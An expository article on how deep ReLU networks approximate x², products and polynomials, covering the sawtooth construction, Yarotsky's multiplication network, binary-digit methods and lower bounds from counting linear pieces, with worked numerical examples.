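# Approximating polynomials with deep ReLU networks: depth, width and the effect of the degree

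## ReLU networks, polynomials and how the error is measured

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers that passes a list of inputs through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of what it receives and applies one simple nonlinear function to every sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Approximation theory studies how closely such a network can match a given target function, and how large the network must be to do so. Polynomials are a natural first target because many other functions can be approximated by polynomials. However, a ReLU network can only approximate a polynomial such as x², because the network's graph consists of straight pieces and the graph of x² curves everywhere.

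### The network

A feedforward ReLU network has an input x with d coordinates, L hidden layers and an output. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, a survey of the field, define it by a short recursion. For a single output, and with some of the letters changed, it comes to:

h(0) = x
h(j) = ReLU(A(j) h(j−1) + b(j)), for j = 1, …, L
f(x) = a · h(L) + c

Here A(j) is a matrix of weights, b(j) is a vector of constants called biases, and ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of h(j) is one unit. The last line is one more weighted sum, with no ReLU after it. The width W is the largest number of units in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers. Conventions differ between papers. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) counts the input and output layers in the depth, so a network with one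 hidden layer has depth 3, and it uses W for the number of weights.

If every hidden layer has W units, the weights and biases together number

(d + 1)W + (L − 1)W(W + 1) + W + 1.

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. In a deep network, most of them are between hidden layers, so their number grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width. A network with one input, one output and ten hidden layers of ten units has 1,021 parameters. Doubling the depth gives 2,121, and doubling the width instead gives 3,841.

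A network with one input, one hidden layer and two units is small enough to work by hand:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The network has seven parameters: input weights 1 and 1, biases 0 and −1/2, output weights 2 and −4, and an output constant of 0. For x between 0 and 1/2, the second unit gives 0 and T(x) = 2x. Between 1/2 and 1, both units are active and T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. So T rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. This function is called the tent map, and the constructions for x² start from it. For x > 1, T(x) is negative, and adding a third unit, 2 ReLU(x − 1), would keep it at 0.

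The tent map has two linear pieces, meaning intervals on which its graph is a straight line. Every ReLU network is also piecewise linear. A unit is active on a given input if its sum before the ReLU is positive. An active unit passes its sum on unchanged, and an inactive one passes on 0. As long as no unit switches between the two, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The slope can change only where some unit switches, and finitely many units allow only finitely many patterns of active and inactive. DeVore and colleagues prove that a network with m hidden units divides the input space into at most 3ᵐ convex regions and is linear on each, with no jumps between them. (The 3 comes from treating each sum as positive, negative or exactly zero.) The actual number of regions for a given width and depth is usually far smaller, and the lower bounds on network size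 depend on it.

No ReLU network, whatever its width or depth, equals x² on an interval. The network's slope changes at only finitely many points, so every interval contains a shorter one on which the network is a straight line. But the slope of x² is 2x, which is not constant on any interval. The same argument applies to every polynomial of degree two or more in one variable.

### Uniform error

Because a ReLU network cannot exactly equal a nonlinear polynomial on an interval, we measure the uniform error ε, the largest absolute difference between the network and the target on the stated domain. For example, the line x − 1/8 approximates x² on [0,1] with ε = 1/8. The absolute difference is 1/8 at x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1 and smaller in between, and no other line does better. On an interval of length h, the best line has error h²/8, so halving the interval cuts the error to a quarter. A network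 with enough short pieces can therefore make the error as small as desired, but never zero.

A uniform error bound of 0.01 means that the network is within 0.01 of the polynomial at every point of the domain. A bound on the average squared error is weaker, because the network could still be far off on a small set of inputs. The domain also has to be bounded, and in most theorems it is the cube [0,1]ᵈ. Over the whole real line, the uniform error in approximating x² is infinite, because a ReLU network in one variable is a straight line far enough from zero, while x² keeps curving upwards.

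### Why polynomials

A monomial is a product of powers of the variables with no coefficient, such as x²y. Its degree is the sum of the exponents, here 3. A polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, and its degree k is the largest degree among them. In d variables there are (d + k)!/(d! k!) monomials of degree at most k. With two variables and k = 3, there are ten: 1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y, xy² and y³. With ten variables and k = 3, there are 286.

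A ReLU network can add and scale exactly, so the difficulty is in approximating the monomials. If a network approximates every monomial in a polynomial to within δ, then the sum of its outputs, weighted by the polynomial's coefficients, approximates the polynomial to within δ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Most of the theory is therefore about approximating products of variables, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly.

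Polynomials matter here mainly because of Taylor's theorem. If a function has bounded derivatives up to order k + 1, then near any point a it is close to a polynomial of degree k whose coefficients come from the derivatives at a. At distance h from a, the error is at most a constant times hᵏ⁺¹. For the exponential function around 0, the polynomial of degree three is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6, which is off by about 0.05 at x = 1 and by about 0.000004 at x = 0.1. We can therefore approximate a smooth function with many polynomials, each accurate on its own small cell. Yarotsky builds networks for general smooth functions this way, laying a grid over the cube and blending the Taylor polynomials at the grid points. Once we know the network size needed for a polynomial, some further calculation gives the size needed for a smooth function.

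### Universal approximation before 2015

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on [0,1]ᵈ to within any ε > 0. The activation function (the nonlinear function in each unit) was sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for the wider class of Borel measurable functions.

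*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) shows that, under mild conditions on the activation function, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree m, each unit computes a polynomial of degree at most m in the inputs, and so does any sum of units, however many there are, so these networks cannot get arbitrarily close to every continuous function. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it. With one input variable, the ReLU case can be shown directly by joining closely spaced points on the target's graph with straight segments and using one unit for each change of slope.

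These universality theorems give no usable estimate of how large a network must be. Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If some continuous function could not be approximated, standard theorems of functional analysis would supply a nonzero signed measure against which every possible unit integrates to zero, and Cybenko showed that no such measure exists. The proof constructs no network, and the theorem does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, wrote that all results of this type reveal "nothing about the rate of approximation". DeVore and colleagues add that polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal approximators, so universality does not distinguish networks from them.

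Some earlier results do bound network size, each with a restriction that matters here. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) proves an integrated squared error of order 1/r with r sigmoidal units, for functions whose Fourier transform satisfies a condition that roughly limits fast oscillation. This bounds the average error but not the uniform error. Pinkus gives a theorem, based on work by Mhaskar in 1996, with error of order r^(−m/d) for functions of d variables with m bounded derivatives. Reaching error ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/m) units. With m = 2 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 units for two variables and ten billion for ten.

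Mhaskar's theorem leaves ReLU out, and the reason is instructive. The activation function σ has to be infinitely differentiable on some interval without being a polynomial there, because the proof first makes polynomials out of units. For x², three units are enough: the combination

[σ(θ + hx) − 2σ(θ) + σ(θ − hx)] / h²

tends to σ″(θ)x² as h shrinks to zero, where θ is any point with σ″(θ) ≠ 0. With ReLU the same combination is exactly 0 for small h when θ ≠ 0, and equals |x|/h, which grows without limit, when θ = 0. ReLU has no curvature to extract. Pinkus does report a bound by Petrushev from 1998 that applies to ReLU, with the same rate in mean-square error, but it stops improving at m = 2 + (d − 1)/2 derivatives. In three variables it guarantees an error of order 1/r and nothing faster, even for a polynomial, which has derivatives of every order.

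Pinkus also doubted the value of this approach, because it is hard to see why anyone should prefer a network with one hidden layer if it does no better than the polynomials used in the proof.

Proofs that a network must have at least a certain size were even scarcer. In *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Approximating Continuous Functions*, Schmitt proved that sigmoidal networks of any depth need at least a constant times (log k)^(1/4) units to approximate polynomials of degree k with error of order 1/k. Schmitt knew of no earlier lower bound for polynomials. This bound is very weak, since (log k)^(1/4) is only about 2 when k is a million. It also ties the error to the degree, and Schmitt knew of no bound showing that the network must grow as the error shrinks for a fixed polynomial.

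### Depth, width and degree

Results since 2015 separate three questions: how fast the error ε falls as layers are added at fixed width, how fast it falls as units are added to the layers at fixed depth, and how both rates change with the degree k. Depth and width need separate treatment because, for x², the error falls exponentially with added layers but only as a power of the width when the depth is fixed. The degree matters because a monomial of degree k takes k − 1 multiplications, each of which introduces an error that the next one can pass on.

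Many recent theorems bound the error in terms of both depth and width, using two whole numbers, N and ℓ, that can be chosen freely. For example, a theorem might guarantee that for every N and ℓ there is a network of width at most 10N + 5 and depth at most 3ℓ (formulas invented for illustration) whose error is at most some expression in N and ℓ. N and ℓ are not themselves the width and depth, so comparing two theorems requires first converting both to W and L.

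| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | width: the largest number of units in a hidden layer |
| L | depth: the number of hidden layers |
| N | width parameter: a free whole number from which a theorem computes W |
| ℓ | depth parameter: a free whole number from which a theorem computes L (many papers write L for it) |
| k | degree of the polynomial |
| d | number of input variables |
| ε | uniform error on the stated domain |
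| n | number of examples in a transformer's prompt |

### Where transformers come in

The last symbol comes from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) represents a prompt as a table with n + 1 rows. Each of the first n rows holds an example, which is a point x and a noisy measurement y of an unknown function at x. The last row holds a new point whose y is missing. An attention layer adds to each row a weighted sum computed from all the rows, with weights that depend on products between their entries. Information passes between rows only in attention layers. A feed-forward layer applies the same small ReLU network, with one hidden layer, to each row separately and adds the result to that row. A transformer block is an attention layer followed by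 a feed-forward layer, and a transformer is a stack of blocks. An in-context estimator is a statistical estimate that a transformer with fixed weights computes from the n examples in its prompt, so it can make predictions for a different function from examples of that function without retraining. The estimator that Ching and colleagues reproduce fits a low-degree polynomial to the examples near the new point. This requires the value of every monomial at every example, which the feed-forward layers must compute. With the attention weights set to zero, a sequence of blocks is a deep ReLU network acting on each row, so the depth required to approximate a monomial of degree k to error ε determines how many blocks are needed.

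## Squaring and multiplying with ReLU units, 2015 to 2017

### Folding the unit interval

The tent map T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) maps [0,1] to itself, so successive layers can apply T repeatedly. Applying it j times gives the j-fold tent map gⱼ, where g₁ = T and gⱼ(x) = T(gⱼ₋₁(x)).

The second application produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) goes back to 0, and T(T(x)) rises and falls again. Each further application doubles the number of tents, because T folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its full length. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) proved that gₛ is a sawtooth of 2^(s−1) identical tents side by side, so it has 2ˢ linear pieces, each with slope 2ˢ or −2ˢ. Ten layers of two units therefore give 1,024 pieces, while twenty units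 in a single hidden layer give at most 21, since each unit adds at most one change of slope.

Telgarsky wanted a function that deep networks compute easily and shallow ones do not. Suppose the 2ˢ points 0, 2⁻ˢ, 2·2⁻ˢ, … are labelled alternately 0 and 1. The sawtooth gₛ equals 0 at the even multiples of 2⁻ˢ and 1 at the odd ones, so it labels every point correctly. A network with a fixed number of layers needs a number of units exponential in s to get even five sixths of the labels right. A year later, in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the argument to several other kinds of unit and noted that similar functions had appeared earlier. For example, Schmitt's lower bound for sigmoidal networks used the map 4z(1 − z), a smooth function similar to the tent.

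The tent has to reach its full height for the folding to work. If it is scaled down to aT with a ≤ 1/2, its output never exceeds 1/2, so the next application uses only the rising half of the tent. After L applications the result is a(2a)^(L−1) T(x), a single smaller tent with no new pieces. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this example to show that the sawtooth's advantage disappears if a network is measured by the norm of its weights instead of its number of units. This does not contradict the results below, which all count units and layers.

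### The square as a sum of sawtooths

Yarotsky's key observation was that x² is x minus a weighted sum of these sawtooths. The reason is a property of the parabola. Take two points a and a + h, and join the points of the graph of x² above them with a straight line. The line minus x² is

a² + (2a + h)(x − a) − x² = (x − a)(a + h − x).

On an interval of length h, the gap between x² and the chord joining its endpoints is 0 at both ends and largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4. It depends on h but not on where the interval lies. If we divide [0,1] into equal intervals and join the points of the graph at their ends, the resulting line is too high by the same amount at every midpoint, so a single sawtooth function can correct all the midpoints at once.

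Start with f₀(x) = x, which agrees with x² at 0 and 1 and is too high by 1/4 at x = 1/2. The tent T is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so f₁(x) = x − T(x)/4 agrees with x² at 0, 1/2 and 1. Now suppose that fₛ₋₁ joins the points of the graph at the multiples of 2^(−(s−1)). The intervals have length h = 2^(−(s−1)), so fₛ₋₁ is too high at each midpoint by h²/4 = 4⁻ˢ. The sawtooth gₛ is 0 at all the old points, 1 at all the midpoints and straight in between. Subtracting gₛ/4ˢ therefore corrects every midpoint and disturbs nothing that was already right. By induction, the function

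fₛ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − gₛ(x)/4ˢ

equals x² at every multiple of 2⁻ˢ and is a straight line between neighbouring multiples.

The intervals of fₛ have length 2⁻ˢ, so by the same gap formula fₛ lies above x² by at most (2⁻ˢ)²/4 = 2^(−2s−2), and it never lies below. Each additional fold divides this bound by four, so s ≥ ½ log₂(1/ε) − 1 folds keep the error to at most ε. With one layer per fold, a depth proportional to log(1/ε) is enough.

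For x = 0.3 and s = 3, the folds are 0.6, then 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, then 2 − 1.6 = 0.4:

| j | gⱼ(0.3) | gⱼ(0.3)/4ʲ | fⱼ(0.3) | error | bound 2^(−2j−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |

The true value is 0.09. After three folds the output is 0.09375, and the error is just inside the bound of 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039.

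There is also an exact formula for the error, which Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*, use as the starting point for a more general theory. Let F(x) = x − x². A short calculation on each half of the interval gives F(x) = T(x)/4 + F(T(x))/4. Substituting this equation into itself s times leaves

fₛ(x) − x² = gₛ(x)(1 − gₛ(x))/4ˢ.

At x = 0.3 and s = 3 the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.6/64 = 0.00375, as in the table. Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, the error is at most 2^(−2s−2). The graph of the error is a row of 2ˢ identical arches, one over each interval.

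Subtracting the constant 2^(−2s−3) from fₛ halves the maximum error, because each straight piece then has equal maximum errors above and below the curve. Yarotsky did not do this, and it would make fₛ(0) nonzero, whereas the multiplication network below needs fₛ(0) = 0.

The sum is much older than neural networks. Archimedes constructed the parabola by the same halving of chords. Replacing 4ʲ with 2ʲ in the sum of the sawtooths gives a function that Teiji Takagi described in 1901, which is continuous everywhere but differentiable nowhere.

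### The size of the squaring network

A plain ReLU network can compute fₛ with three units in each of s hidden layers. Layer j receives gⱼ₋₁ and fⱼ₋₁, both of which equal x at the start, and its units compute

u = ReLU(gⱼ₋₁), v = ReLU(gⱼ₋₁ − 1/2), w = ReLU(fⱼ₋₁).

The weighted sums 2u − 4v and w − (2u − 4v)/4ʲ are then gⱼ and fⱼ, which go into the next layer. The unit w only carries the running total fⱼ₋₁ forward, and ReLU leaves it unchanged because fⱼ₋₁ ≥ x² ≥ 0.

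A ReLU network with nine hidden layers of three units each has 106 parameters and can approximate x² on [0,1] with an error below 10⁻⁶. The function it computes has 512 linear pieces. A network with a single hidden layer needs 512 units to compute the same function on [0,1], one for the initial slope and one for each of the 511 changes of slope.

Yarotsky's own network instead sends each gⱼ straight to the output through skip connections, which jump over layers. Perekrestenko, Elbrächter and colleagues (2018), in *The Universal Approximation Power of Finite-Width Deep ReLU Networks*, removed the skip connections and used five units per layer. Their two extra units keep the tent at 0 for inputs above 1 and allow the running total to be negative. No weight exceeds 4 in absolute value, however small the error has to be.

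The steep slopes of the sawtooths do not make fₛ steep. A change of δ in the input can change gⱼ by up to 2ʲδ, but the sum divides gⱼ by 4ʲ, so that term changes the output by at most 2⁻ʲδ. The slopes of fₛ run from 2⁻ˢ to 2 − 2⁻ˢ, close to the slopes of x², which run from 0 to 2.

Yarotsky proves in Proposition 2 that, for every ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates x² on [0,1] with error at most ε, and its depth, number of weights and number of units are all O(ln(1/ε)).

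### From squares to products

Huang and Zhang show that no folded map gives x³ in the way the tent map gives x². They consider every continuous map φ of an interval into itself that has finitely many linear pieces, and they add up φ, φ applied twice, φ applied three times and so on, with weights that change by a constant factor β from each term to the next. If the sum has a continuous third derivative, it is a polynomial of degree at most two. If it is a true quadratic, β is at least 1/4, so no sum of this kind converges faster than the one built from the tent map. Huang and Zhang stress that the theorem does not restrict ReLU networks in general, but it explains why constructions of this type reach higher degrees by multiplying.

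Two numbers can be multiplied with three squarings, because

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²).

The function fₛ is accurate only on [0,1], so for x and y between −M and M the network must first bring its inputs into that range. All three of x + y, x and y have absolute value at most 2M. For any such number z, z² = 4M²(|z|/2M)², and |z|/2M lies in [0,1]. ReLU units compute the absolute value exactly, as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The multiplication network is then

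P(x, y) = 2M² [ fₛ(|x + y|/2M) − fₛ(|x|/2M) − fₛ(|y|/2M) ].

(Yarotsky's paper prints M²/8 as the factor in front, but dividing the inputs by 2M gives 2M². Only the constants change.)

The factor 2M² also multiplies the errors of the squaring networks. Each of these is off by at most δ = 2^(−2s−2), so the total error is at most 6M²δ. Since fₛ is never too low, the first term can only raise the product, by at most 2M²δ, and the other two can only lower it, by at most 4M²δ. The bound therefore improves to 4M²δ = M²/4ˢ.

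Reaching an error of ε thus takes s ≥ ½ log₂(1/ε) + log₂ M folds, so doubling M requires one more layer. With ε = 0.001, five folds are enough for M = 1 and nine for M = 10. This increase is small, but it recurs at every step when a network multiplies many numbers in a row, because each intermediate result needs its own bound M.

For example, with x = 0.4, y = 0.2, M = 1 and s = 3, the three squaring networks receive 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and return 0.09375, 0.04375 and 0.0125. The output is 2(0.09375 − 0.04375 − 0.0125) = 0.075. The true product is 0.08, so the error is 0.005, within the bound of 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

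With the three-unit layers above, the multiplication network has width 9 and depth s + 1, where the extra layer computes the absolute values. Perekrestenko and colleagues get width 15 from their five-unit version. Yarotsky's Proposition 3 is the general statement. For every M > 0 and every ε between 0 and 1 there is a ReLU network with two inputs such that

- the output differs from xy by at most ε whenever |x| ≤ M and |y| ≤ M;
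- the output is exactly 0 whenever x = 0 or y = 0;
- the depth, the number of weights and the number of units are at most c₁ ln(1/ε) + c₂, where c₁ is an absolute constant and c₂ depends only on M.

If x = 0, the first and third terms of the formula cancel and the second is fₛ(0) = 0, so the output is exactly zero. This matters when a network blends many local polynomials, each multiplied by a weight that vanishes outside a small region. Each polynomial then contributes nothing outside its region. If the outputs there were only small, the errors of thousands of distant pieces could add up.

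### Binary digits in place of folds

Two other constructions appeared in October 2016, the same month as the first version of Yarotsky's paper, and both use the binary digits of the input. *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?* (Liang and Srikant, 2016) allows both ReLU units and threshold units. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise.

Their network first writes x as a binary number, cut off after n digits:

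x̃ = x₀ + x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

It finds the digits one after another in about n layers, with a number of threshold units proportional to n. The square of x̃ is the sum of the terms xᵢ · (x̃/2ⁱ), each of which is a digit times an ordinary number. A single ReLU unit computes such a term exactly, because

xᵢ · a = ReLU(a − 2(1 − xᵢ)) for every a between 0 and 2.

If the digit is 1, the unit outputs a. If the digit is 0, the unit's input is a − 2, which is not positive, so it outputs 0. One more layer of ReLU units therefore turns the digits into x̃². The only error comes from cutting off the digits and is at most 2^(1−n). The depth and the number of units are again O(log(1/ε)).

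In both constructions, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/error, but Yarotsky's needs fewer. In binary, 0.3 begins 0.010011…, so three digits give x̃ = 0.25 and x̃² = 0.0625. The error of 0.0275 is about seven times the error after three folds. In general, x̃² is constant on each interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, so its error shrinks in proportion to the length of the interval. The function fₛ follows the curve with sloping lines, so its error shrinks in proportion to the square of that length. For an error of one in a million, Liang and Srikant's bound requires 21 digits, while Yarotsky's construction needs nine folds.

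The advantage of the digits is that the network has to find them only once. To get x̃³ from x̃², another layer of ReLU units multiplies x̃² by the same digits, and higher powers follow in the same way. For a polynomial of degree k in one variable, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1, Liang and Srikant need O(k + log(k/ε)) layers, O(log(k/ε)) threshold units and O(k log(k/ε)) ReLU units. If Yarotsky's multiplication network computes the powers one after another, the depth is instead about k log(1/ε), because each multiplication needs its own stack of about log(1/ε) layers.

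Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, extract binary digits with ReLU units alone. To find the i-th digit xᵢ of x, they shift x by 2^(−i−1), apply the sawtooth gᵢ and send the result through a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 around 1/2. A unit ReLU(2⁻ⁱy + xᵢ − 1) then multiplies the digit by 2⁻ⁱy, for y in [0,1], and summing these units multiplies x by y, as in binary long multiplication. For x and y in [−M, M], they state a width of 4⌈log(M/ε)⌉ + 13 and a depth of ⌈2 log(M/ε)⌉ + 9. Both width and depth grow with the accuracy, and the ramps need weights of order 1/ε.

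The ramps also cause a more basic problem, because a binary digit jumps between 0 and 1 as x changes but the output of a ReLU network is continuous. Near each jump, a ramp must therefore output something in between. At x = 1/2, every ramp outputs exactly 1/2, so every term ReLU(2⁻ⁱy + 1/2 − 1) is 0 and the network outputs 0 instead of y/2. Steeper ramps narrow the strips where the output is wrong but do not remove them. Narrowing them is enough for the average squared error, Safran and Shamir's main measure, but not for the uniform error in their theorem on multiplication. The network sizes in that theorem are still sufficient, because Yarotsky's multiplication network fits within them.

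### The construction that later work adopted

Later work on polynomials mostly builds on Yarotsky's version. Perekrestenko and colleagues called it a "recent breakthrough" and based their networks for polynomials, cosines and other functions on it. According to Huang and Zhang, E and Wang used the same construction to approximate analytic functions with ReLU networks of fixed width. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) credits several groups with finding the result for x² nearly in parallel, and roughly follows Yarotsky's proof.

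Yarotsky's network is a good choice partly because it uses only ReLU units, so its size can be compared directly with the lower bounds for ReLU networks. Its width stays fixed as the error shrinks, and so does the bound of 4 on the weights of the squaring network. Perekrestenko and colleagues needed bounded weights because they measure a network by the number of bits needed to store it, and larger weights take more bits. The error bound is uniform, so it also holds near the digit changes, and the network's product is exactly zero when either factor is zero.

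Replacing the threshold units in Liang and Srikant's network with steep ramps is not enough to turn it into a ReLU network, because it would then have the same problem near the jumps as Safran and Shamir's. Authors who wanted a uniform bound for pure ReLU networks therefore could not obtain its better dependence on the degree this way, and had to find other ways to improve that dependence.

Digit extraction remained in use, but for a different purpose. Telgarsky's notes trace a similar step to a 1994 proof by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, can simulate any computer program. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) uses it to read stored information out of a single number. If a number θ has the binary digits θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ, the paper's network takes θ and a position i as inputs and outputs the sum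 of the first i digits. Because i is a whole number, the jumps between digits fall between the inputs the network has to handle, so a pure ReLU network can compute the sum exactly.

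## Why a network of fixed depth needs far more width

Each extra layer of three units divides the squaring network's error by four. If the depth stays fixed, the width must instead grow as a power of 1/ε to reach error ε. This is because a network of given width and depth has a limited number of linear pieces, and a function with few linear pieces cannot approximate a parabola closely.

### Counting linear pieces

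A ReLU network with one input, width W and depth L has at most (W + 1)^L linear pieces.

Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a sum of the form wx + b, which crosses zero at most once. The layer's W units therefore switch at no more than W points, which divide the line into at most W + 1 intervals. On each interval, every unit's output is a straight line. Now suppose the first j layers divide the line into at most (W + 1)^j intervals on which all outputs so far are straight lines. On any one of these intervals, each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of straight lines, which is again a straight line and crosses zero at most once. The W units of that layer therefore cut the interval into at most W + 1 parts. After L layers there are at most (W + 1)^L intervals, and the output adds none because it is a weighted sum with no ReLU.

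The argument also holds for networks with connections that skip layers, because the outputs of all earlier layers are still straight lines on the smaller intervals. If the layers have different widths W₁, …, W_L, the bound becomes (W₁ + 1)(W₂ + 1)⋯(W_L + 1).

This bound cannot be improved by much. One layer of W units can compute a zigzag that runs between 0 and 1 in W equal straight pieces (the tent map when W = 2). Applying the zigzag L times gives W^L pieces on [0,1], so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the depth but only as the L-th power of the width.

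### The best fit to x² with P pieces

Let g be a straight line on an interval from a to b, with length h and midpoint m, and let e(x) = x² − g(x) be the error. A straight line satisfies g(a) − 2g(m) + g(b) = 0, so g drops out of the same combination of errors:

e(a) − 2e(m) + e(b) = a² − 2m² + b² = h²/2.

If the error is at most ε at all three points, the left side is at most 4ε, so ε ≥ h²/8. A function with P pieces on [0,1] has at least one piece of length 1/P or more. Its uniform error is therefore at least

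1/(8P²).

Equal pieces attain this minimum, since joining points of the graph gives an error of 1/(4P²) and a constant shift halves it.

Yarotsky's function f_s has P = 2ˢ equal pieces. Without the shift, its error is exactly twice the minimum possible for a function with that many pieces, however a network computes it.

Putting the two steps together, a network of width W and depth L approximates x² on [0,1] with error

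ε ≥ 1/(8(W + 1)^(2L)).

Solving for the width gives W ≥ (8ε)^(−1/(2L)) − 1, and solving for the depth gives L ≥ log(1/(8ε)) / (2 log(W + 1)). At a fixed depth, reducing the error by a factor of 100 multiplies the required width by about 10^(1/L), which is 10 with one hidden layer and about 3.2 with two.

The same bound applies to multiplication. On the line x = y = t, the product xy equals t², and restricting a network to this line gives a one-input network with the same width and depth.

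Since n + 1 ≤ 2ⁿ for every whole number n, a network with N hidden units in total has at most 2ᴺ pieces, whatever its depth. Approximating x² to within ε therefore takes at least ½ log₂(1/(8ε)) hidden units. For ε = 10⁻⁶ that is nine units, and the squaring network uses 27. The size of the squaring network grows logarithmically in 1/ε, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

Folding also comes close to the lower bound when the depth is fixed. Divide [0,1] into p equal parts, let Z be the zigzag with p pieces, and let c(x) be the function that joins the points of the parabola at the ends of the parts. By the gap formula for chords,

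x² = c(x) − Z(x)(1 − Z(x))/p².

The first layer computes c and Z from the same p units. The second layer uses q units to approximate t(1 − t) at t = Z(x) with q straight pieces, and one more unit to carry c(x) forward. The result has pq equal pieces and, after a shift by a constant, an error of 1/(8p²q²). With p = q = 19, the network has 39 units in two hidden layers and an error just under 10⁻⁶. By the lower bound, any network with two hidden layers needs at least 36 units to reach an error of 10⁻⁶.

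### The lower bounds of 2016 and 2017

The three papers from October 2016 that built networks for x² or xy also contain lower bounds. All three bounds come from counting pieces, but they cover wider classes of functions than x² and hold under different conditions.

Liang and Srikant take a differentiable function on [0,1]ᵈ that is strongly convex with parameter μ, which for a twice differentiable function means that its second derivative is at least μ in every direction. If a network of ReLU and threshold units approximates the function with uniform error ε, it has at least log₂(μ/(16ε)) units. For a given depth L their proof gives the sharper bound

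N ≥ L (μ/(16ε))^(1/(2L)).

For x², μ = 2, so μ/(16ε) equals the 1/(8ε) found above. Threshold units do not help, because the three-point argument treats each piece separately and does not require neighbouring pieces to meet.

The proof limits the number of break points, where the slope or the value jumps, to (N/L)^L, which is slightly too low. For example, if the first layer computes the tent map T with two units and the second consists of ReLU(T − 1/4) and ReLU(T − 1/2), the sum of the second layer's units has five breaks, at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, but (N/L)^L is only 4. If we use the product bound from above instead, and the output is a plain weighted sum, the argument gives N ≥ L[(μ/(16ε))^(1/(2L)) − 1] at depth L and half of the stated logarithmic bound in general. The dependence on ε stays the same.

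Yarotsky's theorem drops the convexity assumption and covers every twice continuously differentiable function f on [0,1]ᵈ that is not a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A network with a fixed number L of hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2L)) units, where c depends on f and L. The proof picks a line segment inside the cube along which f curves in one direction only, and restricts the network to that segment. For x², this gives U ≥ ½(8ε)^(−1/(2L)), where U is the total number of units. The exponent is the same as before, but the constant is weaker because the proof bounds the number of pieces by (2U)^L, as if every layer contained all the units.

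A network might avoid these bounds by being inaccurate only on a small set of inputs, since they concern the largest error. Safran and Shamir rule this out by bounding the average squared error over the cube. For a twice continuously differentiable function f, choose a λ > 0, and let σ be the volume of the largest connected region in which the second derivative of f along some fixed direction is at least λ. Every ReLU network with width W and L hidden layers then has an average squared error of at least

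(5/4096) · λ²σ⁵ / (2W)^(4(L+1)).

(Their own exponent is 4l, where the depth l includes the output layer.) They have a sharper result for quadratic functions of one variable. The best line approximating x² on an interval of length h has an integrated squared error of h⁵/180. If P intervals have lengths that add up to 1, the sum of the fifth powers of those lengths is smallest when they are equal, so the average squared error is at least 1/(180P⁴). The root-mean-square error is then at least about 1/(13.4P²), compared with 1/(8P²) for the uniform error. Using the average error instead of the largest therefore reduces the number of pieces needed by only about a quarter.

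The table shows the network size each bound requires to approximate x² with an error of 10⁻⁶, which takes at least 354 linear pieces. For Safran and Shamir, the error is the root mean square error and the entry is the width of the widest layer. The other entries are total numbers of hidden units. The last row uses the folding construction, with up to five folding layers and single units that carry the result through any remaining layers.

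| Bound for x² at 10⁻⁶ | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece count, (W + 1)^L | 36 | 12 | 7 |
| Liang and Srikant, as published | 38 | 17 | 27 |
| Yarotsky | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Safran and Shamir (width) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Units that suffice | 39 | 21 | 36 |

At depth 20 the piece count adds no constraint, since a network with 20 hidden layers has at least 20 units anyway. The numbers at depth 2 are also modest, because an error of 10⁻⁶ is not very small. At an error of 10⁻¹², a network with two hidden layers needs at least 1,188 units, while 57 units are enough in a network with 19 layers of three units each.

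### What piece counting says about the degree

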